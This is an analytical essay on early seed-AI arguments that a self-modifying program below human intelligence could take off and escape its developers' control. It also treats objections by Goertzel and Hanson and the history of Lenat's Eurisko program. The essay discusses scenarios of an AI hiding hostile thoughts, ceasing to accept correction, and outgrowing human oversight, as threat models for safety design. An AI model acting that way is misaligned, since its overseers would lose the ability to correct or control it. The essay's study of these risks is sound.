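# Early seed-AI arguments that a system below human level could improve itself beyond its developers' control

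## The claim, its authors and its terms

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence designed to understand and redesign itself, so that each improvement helps it make the next. Between about 2000 and 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Singularity Institute, a small American non-profit, argued that such a program might begin to improve itself while still well below human intelligence. They argued that its developers might then lose control of it with little warning, while it was still a prototype.

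The idea of runaway self-improvement is older than the seed-AI arguments. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at all such activities could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Good's machine starts above human level. The Singularity Institute's writers asked whether self-improvement could start at a lower level. In a much later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky restates Good's thesis as a claim about a "sufficiently advanced" machine intelligence that builds a smarter version of itself, which in turn builds a smarter one. The dispute is over how advanced the first machine must be. Yudkowsky also concedes that hardly anyone had tried to treat the thesis formally.

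### The texts

Yudkowsky (1999) claimed in *Re: AI*, a November mailing-list message, to have invented the term "seed AI". He described a program that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture. The program redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses that intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes clever enough to create nanotechnology, the manufacture of objects to atomic specifications. He was replying to a correspondent who had mocked talk of a seed AI becoming humanity's nemesis, and wrote that he was certainly not worrying about that himself.

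Nineteen months later he had written a near-book-length treatise on how to prevent a disaster. It grew out of a longer design document. In May 2000 Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, announced a text on how to build a self-improving AI, and Yudkowsky, in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a Published*, told readers of the Foresight Institute's website that it dealt with general intelligence and with the special problems of a program that rewrites itself. The Singularity Institute came into being that July, according to a note in *The Plan to Singularity*, an earlier manifesto of Yudkowsky's that the new organisation made largely obsolete. (The institute later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

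In January 2001 Yudkowsky put an unfinished section on "Friendly AI" online with the design document. The section grew so much that in May he split the document in two. *General Intelligence and Seed AI* covered the theory of how a seed AI might work. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), released on 15 June, grew out of the other half and is the fullest source for the argument about early takeoff. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002) condensed the theory into a chapter for a book edited by Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had warmly praised *Creating Friendly AI*. The editors had planned to call the book *Real AI* but published it as *Artificial General Intelligence*.

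Much of the debate took place on two mailing lists. Yudkowsky ran SL4, a list for people already familiar with ideas about superhuman intelligence. The AGI list brought together people trying to build general-purpose AI, including Goertzel, who disagreed with Yudkowsky about what tests on a young AI could show. The list messages are informal, but on some points they are more precise than the treatises. A message from August 2001 is the clearest statement of what Yudkowsky expected.

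### Seed AI, takeoff and Friendliness

In the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky defines a seed AI as one designed for self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements to itself raise its ability to make further improvements. The definition doesn't specify how capable the program is or how far it can get without help. Later usage has been looser. The entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky went on to found, describes a seed AI as a general intelligence that starts from a minimal level and rewrites its own code without human intervention until it reaches human or superhuman reasoning. This definition includes the low starting point and the independence from programmers, both of which the original argument had to establish. The term also reached the academic literature, where *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity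 via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed types of self-improving program and the limits that computation places on them.

The takeoff threshold is the point at which self-improvement begins to sustain itself without human help. The takeoff is what happens after that point, and a "hard" takeoff is very quick. Yudkowsky was not consistent about how quick. The treatise's glossary gives days or hours for the passage to superintelligence (ability enormously beyond any human's), while a table elsewhere in it gives weeks or hours. Two months later, in *Milestones for GISAI*, a message to SL4, Yudkowsky (2001) defined a hard takeoff without a time range, as a climb that needs no significant further human input and does not halt until the AI has passed human intelligence by a wide margin. He also warned that an AI does not enter a hard takeoff merely by starting to modify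 its own code. The wider of his two time ranges is more useful, so here a hard takeoff means a rise from the threshold to superintelligence within weeks or hours, and a soft takeoff means one that takes years or longer.

Friendliness, with a capital F, is Yudkowsky's term for a goal system that stays beneficial to humans as the AI changes itself. The term refers to the AI's behaviour, not to human feelings of friendship copied into a machine. He divided the work into three problems: content, which is getting a particular decision right; acquisition, which is building an AI that can learn what is right; and structure, which is building an AI that wants to learn it. He thought only structure was unique to the field, because an AI can modify itself. He reasoned that programmers can correct a wrong decision later if the AI accepts correction, but an AI that rewrites itself will remain willing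 to accept correction only if its own goals support it.

### Five premises

None of these texts sets out the argument in numbered steps. Assembled from them, it has five premises.

1. The threshold can lie below human level. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky makes the threshold depend on two things only, the computing power available and the program's skill at rewriting its own source code. General intelligence is not on the list. He drew an uncomfortable corollary: the longer researchers take to build AI, the more computing power they will have when they succeed, and the lower the level of intelligence at which a hard takeoff becomes possible.

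2. Improvements feed further improvements. Evolution built most of the human brain before general intelligence existed, so it could not use intelligence in the construction. An AI project can begin with a crude general intelligence and, as Yudkowsky argues in *Levels of Organization*, use it at once as a tool for building more.

3. The rise is fast. A neuron fires about 200 times a second, and a 2 GHz processor runs through two billion cycles in the same time, ten million times as many. Yudkowsky thought that a machine which exploited this speed fully could conceivably go a very long way in an hour.

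4. The rise gives little warning. In a hard takeoff, AIs of roughly human ability would exist very briefly or not at all, so developers would get no period of practice with an equal. Nor would the first sign be easy to read. A sudden burst of self-improvement may simply peter out, and Yudkowsky expected nearly every such alarm to be false, though he still wanted a mechanism for controlled ascent, a deliberate slowing of the AI while its programmers caught up.

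5. Good behaviour before the rise does not show what follows. The factors that make a takeoff possible have, on Yudkowsky's account, no connection with how much Friendliness the programmers have managed to put in. If a very primitive system took off, there would be no guarantee that the resulting mind pursued goals in anything like the form its makers had written and tested.

These premises can fail separately, with different consequences. Without feedback between improvements, there is no takeoff. If the feedback exists but the threshold is at human level, developers face Good's original problem and have some idea when the danger begins. If the rise takes years, a lack of warning would need another cause, such as inattention or concealment by the AI. The premise about behaviour depends least on speed, because a program could change slowly and still end up with goals that earlier tests had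 not revealed.

### Precaution and prediction

*Creating Friendly AI* lists several of these premises in a table of assumptions for designing a safe AI, which readers can easily mistake for a forecast. Yudkowsky introduces the table with the example of a toll bridge. An investor who wants a conservative estimate of revenue assumes that half as many drivers as expected will use the bridge. An engineer who wants a conservative design assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Their assumptions are opposite because they need to avoid different mistakes. Similarly, a careful forecaster of AI assumes that progress will be slow and will depend on people, while someone designing an AI to stay safe should assume the reverse.

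| Question | Conservative for a forecaster | Conservative for a designer of Friendly AI |
|---|---|---|
| How does self-improvement proceed? | Slowly, with human help or practice in the real world | Rapidly and under the AI's own direction, perhaps with no human input during the changes |
| What does takeoff require? | Intelligence near the human level | Self-modification, even without general intelligence |
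| How long does the rise take? | Months or years to pass human ability | Weeks or hours to superintelligence |
| What must Friendliness survive? | Minor changes in intelligence, outlook and architecture | Drastic changes in all of them |
| How much power does the AI have? | It needs human cooperation to succeed and survive | It has its own advanced nanotechnology and may have no need to bargain |
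| What if something goes wrong? | Someone switches off the first version | The first version to pass human level must contain no unrecoverable error |

A second table extends the method to other problems the designer should plan for: faulty hardware, programmers who have made fundamental philosophical errors, and an AI whose thinking is opaque and which could probably hide hostile thoughts if it tried.

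The case for planning this way rests partly on how many people a failure would endanger. A failure in an AI that runs a city's traffic endangers a few million people, while a failure in a superintelligence endangers billions, about a thousand times as many. Multiplying probability by the number of people endangered therefore gives a 0.1% chance of the superintelligence scenario the same weight as the certainty of the traffic scenario. Yudkowsky did not consider himself bound by this arithmetic, but he still held that the choice of scenarios to prepare for should depend on how much harm they would do as well as on how likely they are.

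He also saw that the method fails when engineers make their assumptions so severe that no design can meet them. His example is an early takeoff. If the system that takes off is stupid enough, he was not sure that any amount of programming or training could give it goals that would last into superhuman intelligence. This is a problem for the precaution, because a lower threshold means the safeguards must be in place earlier, when there is less in the program for them to work on.

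In the next section of the treatise, Yudkowsky predicts an ultrarapid takeoff and doesn't merely assume one as a precaution. He says he pictures it producing an extremely powerful AI because he thinks this is "actually the most likely scenario", so evidence can count against the claim. That passage predicts only the speed of the takeoff. It doesn't predict that the takeoff would start without general intelligence, and the table lists the starting point in a separate row.

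The August 2001 message to SL4 supplies the missing forecast. In it Yudkowsky divides the growth of a seed AI into three stages. At first the program modifies itself unintelligently, by mechanical tinkering, while its builders work towards general intelligence. In the middle stage it turns that intelligence on its own design and begins to write itself in machine code. In the last, its skills, especially at design, rise to human level, or it acquires more hardware. He then gives three answers to the question of when takeoff begins:

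- A true conservative should assume that humanlike intelligence arrives only in the last stage, after a great deal of work.
- For the purposes of Friendly AI, the designer should assume that a hard takeoff could conceivably begin in the middle stage or even the first.
- His own unconstrained guess was that it would come after the AI had a humanlike kind of intelligence and "significantly before" it equalled a human.

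He predicted a takeoff below human level, but in a system that could already think generally. He treated a takeoff in a mindless system as a risk to guard against, because he believed he knew how to build several things that together would suffice for a takeoff but could not tell whether all of them were needed. AIs have advantages that humans lack, so a program without some human faculty was not necessarily safe.

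The forecast and the precaution call for different rebuttals. Showing that a takeoff without general intelligence is improbable does not refute the forecast, since Yudkowsky agreed that it was improbable. Nor does it refute the precaution, because guarding against a very large loss can be sensible even when the loss is unlikely. A critic of the precaution would have to show that the chance is negligible even against those stakes, or that the burden of the safeguards outweighs their benefit. A defender, though, needs to put a bound on the probability, because otherwise a large enough loss would justify preparing for almost anything. The table contains no probabilities, and the nearest Yudkowsky came to giving one was to describe the risk when Douglas Lenat first switched on Eurisko, a self-modifying program of the early 1980s, as "real (albeit tiny)".

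### What counts as infrahuman

The remaining term, "below human level", is the hardest to apply. Yudkowsky ranked AIs, in ascending order, as prehuman, infrahuman, near-human, human-equivalent, transhuman and superintelligent. The two lowest levels are both below human ability. He usually used "prehuman" for infantlike or tool-like programs and "infrahuman" for a fairly mature AI that was capable of general thought but not yet close to human level.

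A ladder implies a single scale, but actual programs don't fit neatly on one. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, four years before the treatise appeared, yet it could only play chess. Yudkowsky's own definitions run into this problem. He defines human-equivalence as a level of ability "in some domain", which he admits is ambiguous, and a near-human AI may have some abilities above the human level and others below it. The language models of the 2020s are uneven in the same way, over a far wider range of work.

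The unevenness matters to the argument because the threshold, as Yudkowsky describes it, depends on one skill. A program might be better than every human programmer at rewriting its own code but still be poor at judging people, planning a project or noticing that a task made no sense. If that program took off, the first premise would be true, even though "below human level" would be an odd description of its programming ability.

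"Infrahuman" therefore means below human level in general intelligence, though possibly above it at particular tasks. It covers both of Yudkowsky's lowest rungs. The shortfall must be broad enough that people still supply much of the judgement a competent human worker would bring to the same range of jobs. If one missing skill were enough, almost any system would qualify, and the first premise would be true by definition. The infrahuman range includes systems with no general intelligence, but Yudkowsky's forecast applies only to those with some.

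## Why takeoff was thought possible below human-level intelligence

Yudkowsky based his case for a low threshold on the two quantities he thought decisive, computing power and skill at rewriting source code. More of one can make up for less of the other. A program that is bad at choosing changes to itself can still progress if it has the computing power to try many and keep the ones that work, while a program that chooses well needs fewer trials.

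Evolution is the extreme case of trial without skill. In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky describes it as design and testing with an intelligence of zero. Mutations are random, selection tests whole organisms, and nothing anticipates how conditions will change. Evolution still produced humans, so a process can produce general intelligence without having it, but it needs an enormous number of trials. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky cites an estimate that evolution went through between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms before producing humans. He adds that the evolutionary algorithms and computers of the time could not have designed even the equivalent of a spider's brain.

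Human programmers are near the opposite extreme from evolution. They make few changes and choose them with insight, and in some sixty years of AI research they had not started a takeoff either. Yudkowsky saw a wide range of possibilities between the two. A program might search more efficiently than evolution and understand less than a computer scientist, yet make far more changes than any scientist could. It could also use each improvement to look for the next one, which evolution never did.

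### Ten advantages of a machine

In the third part of *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky lists ten advantages that an artificial mind might have over a human one. The most important for the argument that takeoff could begin below human level is a sense for code. People have specialised brain machinery for seeing shapes but none for reading programs, so they have to reason their way through them. Yudkowsky compares a programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex, and he blames this handicap for the fragility of software. Developers who had learned to give an AI senses could give it one for code, covering everything from high-level languages to machine instructions. He thought an AI with such a sense might beat people at programming before it matched them in general intelligence.

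Better introspection would also help an AI improve itself. A person can think about a thought but cannot watch a memory form or adjust a neuron. An AI with access to its own workings could see which process was failing and needed changing.

Processors are so much faster than neurons that an AI could do simple, routine reasoning far more quickly than a person, and therefore do more of it. Computer hardware also suits self-improvement because it can record what a program did, copy data without loss and carry out long, exact calculations. A program with these abilities can test a change on a perfect copy of itself.

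Yudkowsky also expected an AI to combine deliberate and automatic thought. It could run an exact algorithm while reasoning, as if Garry Kasparov could add a computer's search to his intuitive view of a chessboard. It could also apply deliberate thought to tasks that human brains do automatically, such as forming categories. Either ability would let an AI with modest general intelligence do more.

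Two more advantages increase the other quantity, computing power. The first is that an AI can absorb new hardware. Yudkowsky estimated that the prefrontal cortex grew sixfold relative to other primates' over the five million years before modern humans, and that computing power, doubling every eighteen months, would grow sixfold in 3.9 years. A project with an impressive result might also attract the money to buy hundreds of times more computing power. The second is that AIs could pool their thoughts and skills directly, or merge into one large mind. Yudkowsky observed that one human has a much greater advantage over six chimpanzees than six humans have over one human.

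Another pair of advantages comes from how much evolution left to improve. Evolution left people with traits that no longer serve their goals, such as boredom with useful work. It also missed every design that requires several simultaneous changes, each harmful without the others. For example, the genetic code uses 64 codons to specify twenty amino acids and a stop signal, but evolution can't reassign the spare codons because doing so would break almost everything already built on the code. A designer who can plan several changes together can make improvements that evolution could not.

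The tenth advantage is recursive self-improvement, so listing it assumes what the other nine were meant to make plausible. Not all of those nine support an early takeoff. The room for better designs explains how far an AI might rise, but gives little reason to expect an early start. The sense for code, introspection, speed and suitable hardware matter more to the threshold for takeoff, because they could raise a program's output as a programmer without raising its general intelligence.

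Yudkowsky warned that the strengths of ordinary programs would not necessarily carry over to a real AI, any more than the traits of amoebas carry over to people. He also acknowledged that the brain had far more raw computing power than any machine of 2002, built-in support for recognising patterns, and a long record of working. The sense for code was still a proposal, and he was waiting for funds to start building.

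### The multiplication factor

Whether such a program takes off depends on how many further improvements each improvement leads to. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms while the rest escape. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting atoms. Adding bricks raised k because a neutron then had more atoms to hit on its way out, and cadmium rods lowered it by absorbing neutrons.

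On 2 December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team pulled a control rod out of a nuclear pile six inches at a time. After each step the neutron level rose and then flattened out. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. The average number of new fissions caused by each fission, known as k, had risen above 1, to 1.0006.

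Suppose each improvement to a self-improving AI leads to k more on average, where k is constant and all improvements are the same size. One initial improvement leads to k more, those lead to k² more, and so on, for a total of 1 + k + k² + k³ + …. This sum approaches 1/(1−k) if k is below 1 and grows without limit if k is 1 or more.

| k | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 20 rounds | Eventual limit |
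|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 21 | none |
| 1.1 | 7.7 | 64 | none |

In practice, programmers keep making improvements. If k is 0.9, each of their improvements eventually leads to ten in total, so the project advances ten times as fast as it would without the AI's additions. If the programmers stop, progress gradually stops too. An AI can therefore greatly speed up its own development while k is still below 1, but a takeoff requires the AI's improvements to sustain the process without the programmers.

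The speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each round takes as well as on k. In Fermi's pile, about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed because they came from the decay of fission products. Without them k would have been 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that must wait for new chip factories is slowed in the same way, but an AI that only needs to rewrite its software avoids that delay.

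Yudkowsky said that he did not intend the pile as an argument by analogy about AI. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate in advance which layer of bricks would raise the pile's k above 1, but nobody could make such a calculation for a mind. The simple sum also leaves out that improvements differ in size, and that k can change as the easy ones run out or as the AI gets better at finding hard ones. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, asked whether a given increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

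Yudkowsky sketched three outcomes, each with an argument behind it.

- **k below 1, an "intelligence fizzle".** Many computing problems demand exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. If an AI invests an amount of work w and gets back only its logarithm, reinvesting the return hardly helps. With 1,000 units of work and natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908 units. Adding that to the original investment raises the return to 6.915, where it stays.
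- **k slightly above 1, an "intelligence combustion".** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades by reinvesting its discoveries. AIs would join it gradually, and no single AI would contribute more than a small part of the progress in computer science. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.
- **k well above 1, an "intelligence explosion".** The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not demand exponentially more effort from evolution. An AI could also reinvest its gains in its own design, which people cannot do with their brains.

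These arguments draw on evidence from search problems, economies and fossils. None includes a measurement of k in a program that modifies itself, and they lead to different conclusions about whether k is above 1.

### What the early texts assumed about k

Yudkowsky raises the same question in other terms in two later texts. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) briefly compares the threshold to the critical mass of a fission bomb. *Levels of Organization* (2002) asks whether tipping one domino brings down one more, a handful or the whole row. Yudkowsky also compares self-improvement to climbing a ladder, where the improvements visible from each rung have to be enough to reach the next. The ladder is in one respect a better model than a constant k, because it allows for an AI that makes every improvement it can see and then gets stuck.

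He described four stages on the way up:

1. The AI applies fixed routines until they run out, like an optimising compiler, which makes a program run faster without changing what the program does.
2. It searches for improvements, but must spend exponentially more computing power for each equal gain.
3. It always has plenty of small improvements to make, but only the programmers can make it clever enough to see new kinds.
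4. Some of its own improvements make it clever enough to see new kinds.

In the first three stages, the AI cannot keep the process going alone, so k is below 1 for the purposes of takeoff. In the fourth, k might reach 1, but the word "some" means the process could still stall. Yudkowsky ended his list there and pointed out that it omitted the obvious next stages, in which the AI equals its programmers and then continues without them. He remarked that researchers treated the subject as taboo.

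His own account gives good reasons to expect a low k at the start. A weak AI can understand only small parts of itself and needs programmers to supply clear measures of success. If it has rewritten only a few components, a rise in its intelligence can feed back only through those few. He concluded that developers could not count on exponential growth from "an unintelligent core", and he expected human work to dominate the early stages entirely.

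He countered that it would be a strange coincidence if the limits on all possible minds lay exactly at the human level, the level of the first species intelligent enough to study its own evolution. This is a reasonable argument against a ceiling at human level, but it doesn't show where takeoff begins. Even if there is no ceiling, k could first reach 1 at the human level or above it.

Yudkowsky classed evolution as weakly self-improving, because the process stays constant while the stock of genes it works on grows richer. Evolution's success shows that small steps can lead from simple organisms to general intelligence, but it doesn't show that a weak program could take those steps with the computing power of a research project.

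Writing from the viewpoint of someone who asks how soon a takeoff could conceivably happen, Yudkowsky said that "we have no idea" where open-ended self-improvement begins. The early texts gave reasons why k might reach 1 below the human level, but they assumed that it would. Not knowing where the threshold lies can justify a safeguard, but it is weak support for a forecast that takeoff will begin below the human level.

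### Whether programming skill is enough

The weakest inference is from programming skill to the ability to redesign a mind. "Rewriting source code" covers jobs of very different difficulty, as Yudkowsky's own scale of code understanding shows. At the lowest level, the AI changes code without changing the algorithm. At the second, it understands what a piece of code is for, so it can recognise that two different data structures do the same job. At the third, it can connect a simple measure of usefulness, such as how quickly a concept comes to mind, to a particular algorithm, and can then invent and test alternatives. At the fourth, it has a concept of intelligence as the product of the whole system and can trace that concept down to individual lines of code.

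A narrow program can reach the lower levels. According to Yudkowsky, only an AI at the top level can invent a process that contributes to intelligence in a new way and fit it into the rest of the system. To do that, the AI needs to understand what minds do and how their parts depend on one another, which is already a large part of general intelligence.

The formula in *Creating Friendly AI*, which leaves out general intelligence, can be read in two ways, depending on what programming skill means. A program can be skilled at making existing algorithms run faster without having general intelligence, but the gains soon run out. If the skill is designing better ways of thinking, the gains may continue, but the skill then includes general intelligence. *Levels of Organization* mostly fits the second reading. In it, Yudkowsky writes that true recursive self-improvement appears only after an AI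 has achieved significant general intelligence. Later he allows that "in theory" general cognition might not be required, since evolution worked without it.

In 2008, Yudkowsky listed his positions in *What I Think, If Not Why*, written during a long public debate with Hanson. A reader argued in the comments that a machine that learns to optimise FOR loops, which repeat a block of code, could improve its entire code base, but only once and in one limited way. Another commenter answered that a machine able to learn this must have a general ability to learn, and so would find more improvements. But the first reader had already pointed out that software tools had been tidying up code automatically for decades without learning anything. Yudkowsky replied that he had made the same point about self-optimising compilers. A compiler that optimises itself runs faster, but it finds the same optimisations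 as before.

The compiler example also partly supports early takeoff. Compilers took over most low-level optimisation from people without understanding programs as well as people do. They were faster and could do far more of this tedious work, which was rarely worth a programmer's time. Yudkowsky thought a more advanced AI might apply the same fast, extensive optimisation to higher levels of its own design.

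People could also supply some of the understanding that a narrow program lacks. If they write a good enough measure of intelligence, the program can search for changes that raise its score without knowing why they work. Evolution did something similar, with reproduction as the measure. But the measure must keep tracking general ability as the program changes. If people have to notice when it fails and write a better one, the program still depends on them and takeoff has not begun. A measure that never needed replacing might let a narrow program improve a great deal, but none of the early texts describes one.

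### Goertzel's objection

Ben Goertzel was one of the few people who took takeoff seriously, but he disputed the low threshold. He had held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, which had helped fund his open-source project OpenCog. In 2010 he set out his disagreements in an essay on what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that anyone who built an advanced general AI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. The IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, carried the essay on its website.

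Goertzel accepted that a hard takeoff was possible and said he could not confidently estimate its odds. But he thought it "very unlikely" until some system had very obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He complained that he had never found a clear argument for the institute's position, and said that showing a disaster is possible does not show that it is likely.

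Goertzel's threshold matters because he wanted to build artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot maids, study their ethics and their thinking, and let people decide what to do next based on what they learned. Those early systems are reasonably safe to experiment on if takeoff requires something like a brilliant human mind, but if a much duller system can take off, the experiments themselves are dangerous.

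The essay sets a higher threshold than *Creating Friendly AI* does, but neither work derives its threshold. The essay records the judgement of someone who was trying to build such a system. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* contains a better argument for Goertzel's side, where Yudkowsky considers the possibility that mice would do little better than chance at modifying mice. If designing minds is like that, an AI contributes almost nothing to its own improvement until it can do computer science about as well as people. Until then, people must do nearly all the work of improving it.

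Hanson raised a different doubt in *Goertzel on Friendly AI* (2010), a blog post that excerpted the essay. He was sceptical that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. He thought world economic growth would probably speed up suddenly, partly because of machine intelligence. On this view, the k of the whole economy matters much more than the abilities of a single program below human level.

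The reply to Goertzel is that an AI's skill at designing AI need not match its general ability. Yudkowsky thought a takeoff required far less than Good's all-round superhuman machine, because an AI could be extremely good at computer science, and so able to improve itself, while remaining worse than humans at other things, such as charming and manipulating people.

This shows that an AI need not match people at everything. It is a weaker objection to Goertzel's claim, because designing AI itself takes many abilities, including choosing which problems to attack, interpreting failed experiments, and predicting how a change to one component will affect the others. A program that did all this as well as good researchers would lack very little of general intelligence, and poor social skills would hardly put it below human level. For takeoff to be possible below human level, a program would have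 to be weak in some of these research abilities and compensate with speed, persistence or a feel for code. That is possible, but it does not follow from the fact that talents are uneven.

### Yudkowsky's later estimates

In 2001, Yudkowsky's best guess was that takeoff would begin well before an AI equalled a human. His later statements are less definite about the lowest level of intelligence at which it could begin.

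*What I Think, If Not Why* places the threshold for takeoff at, "or probably considerably before", a slightly superhuman mind able to write its own textbooks on AI theory. The essay calls such a mind an upper bound because it could understand and improve everything that had gone into its own design. A point considerably before that could be below human level or right at it. The essay explicitly lists positions without justifications.

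The institute's public case then shifted to a claim that was easier to defend. In their overview, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both of the institute, describe an intelligence explosion that starts from human-level AI, so their argument doesn't depend on any claim about systems below human level.

Yudkowsky returned to the question the following year. His upper bound was an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, working on computer science in greater depth and on more lines at once than any human designers had managed. If even that AI could not build something better than itself, people could not do so either. His lower bound was improved versions of compilers and evolutionary algorithms, which he thought would fall well short. His median estimate was somewhere in the middle, and he admitted that it rested mostly on ignorance. The range includes Goertzel's highly intelligent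 human, so by this time the two men disagreed less about the threshold than their rhetoric suggests. Yudkowsky also set a higher threshold for a project that took Friendliness seriously, because its AI would need to know enough computer science to check its changes before making them.

He gave another reason for worry that does not depend on where the threshold lies. Researchers keep building programs that use new combinations of intelligence and amount of search. None had taken off, so he gave the next one much less than a 50% chance of doing so. But the attempts continue for decades, and the chance that one eventually succeeds is much higher than the chance for any particular one. This is a sound reason not to treat past failures as proof of safety, but it does not show that the successful program will be below human level, since the same reasoning applies if k first reaches 1 at human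 level or above.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky told Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and funder of AI-safety work, that the threshold for takeoff should not be very far above the human level and "may be below it". He thought a von Neumann who could think at high speed, read his own source code and experiment on copies of himself would very probably cross it, and that noticeably less brilliant people might too. He also thought an AI made of separable parts that it could test one at a time might begin takeoff while "in some sense dumber than human". But he firmly predicted takeoff only for systems well above von Neumann's level, and was less sure the further below that level a system was. For twenty years he had considered takeoff from below human level possible, but had been confident only about a much higher starting point.

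He also drew a distinction, missing from the early texts, between an AI improving itself and its developers improving it by adding hardware or training it for longer. The developers' work might raise its performance steeply before it is able to improve itself. A system could cross the whole range below human level this way, with people doing all the improving and k still at zero. Yudkowsky conceded that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had advanced faster and sooner in the 2010s than he had argued to Hanson.

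## Eurisko, the self-modifying program behind the worry

When Yudkowsky wrote about takeoff from below human level, he could point to one real program, Eurisko. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived it in 1976 and worked on it for the next six years. Eurisko searched for useful new ideas in several fields, including its own method of searching. Its general intelligence was far below human level, but it could change its own rules and some of its code.

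### From AM to Eurisko

Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate. According to Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections of objects. He also gave it heuristics, rules of thumb that suggest what to try without guaranteeing success. Lenat gave their number as 250 in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*. One heuristic was to look for examples of any new concept, and another was to generalize a concept that had few examples.

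AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts in an hour. It went from sets to the natural numbers, and from the union of two sets to addition and then multiplication. A heuristic that favoured the inverses of interesting functions led from multiplication to divisors. Another that favoured extreme cases led to numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes.

After about 200 discoveries, AM's results began to get worse. It defined numbers that were both odd and even, and the share of its concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat suspected that the heuristics no longer suited the work, because he had written them for sets and AM was now dealing with numbers. He added a few new ones by hand, and the share of good concepts rose slightly. He then decided to store heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so that the program could apply its heuristics to each other and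 find new ones itself. In principle, better heuristics would then help the program find still better ones, which is recursive self-improvement.

### One cycle of the program

Eurisko stored its knowledge in "units", records with named slots. The unit for a weapon in a war game listed its type, its range and its worth, a score from 0 to 1,000. A heuristic was also a unit, with slots for the conditions under which it applied and the actions it took. Lenat, in *EURISKO*, his main paper on the program, describes three nested loops, which choose a topic, then a task, then a heuristic. One pass goes roughly like this:

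1. Eurisko selects a topic, such as games or number theory. Each topic has an agenda, a ranked list of tasks with the reasons for doing them.
2. It checks whether the reasons for the top task still hold. If they have weakened enough to put the task below the next one, it moves the task down the list and checks again.
3. It collects the heuristics attached to the task's subject and to more general subjects. A quick test removes most of the irrelevant ones, and a slower test checks the rest.
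4. The remaining heuristics carry out their actions. They may create a concept, alter one, propose a conjecture or add tasks to the agenda.
5. Eurisko records the results and the time and memory used. A failed task usually goes back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed.

Over many passes, the worth of a unit rises or falls with its usefulness.

Lenat follows a heuristic called H12 through this process. H12 had succeeded many times, so another heuristic recommended making a more general version of it. Eurisko did this by changing an AND to an OR in H12's quick test. The new version passed the quick test far more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against ever replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. After trying out the rules and recording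 how they performed, it kept the AND/OR rule and a variant of another. A failed change to one heuristic had altered how the program would change heuristics in future, which is a very small-scale example of the kind of feedback a takeoff needs.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success came in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Players in its Trillion Credit Squadron tournament designed fleets on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about fifty adjustable features and a fleet could include a hundred ships, so nobody could test every design. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand and supplied a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and drew design rules from the differences between winners and losers. Its first alterations were random, but these design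 rules guided the later ones.

The search took 1,300 hours of processor time and, by Johnson's account, about 10,000 battles. The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It also had a tiny ship that was almost impossible to hit, an idea that came from a simulation in which a lifeboat outlasted the rest of its fleet. Most other players brought about twenty ships with enormous guns. In a typical battle, Eurisko's fleet lost about fifty ships while destroying all twenty of the enemy's. Eurisko won the 1981 national championship, although Lenat had never played the game before. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again, this time mostly with fast, unarmoured ships. They told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he won a third time, so he stopped entering.

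Eurisko had found loopholes in the rules, and Lenat did not think it had learned much about naval warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, but said that neither could have won alone. The program produced all the innovative designs and recognised the value of most of them. Lenat read its results after about every twelve hours of running, removed heuristics he considered wrong and rewarded those he liked. He thought some errors would have wasted enormous amounts of time without these corrections.

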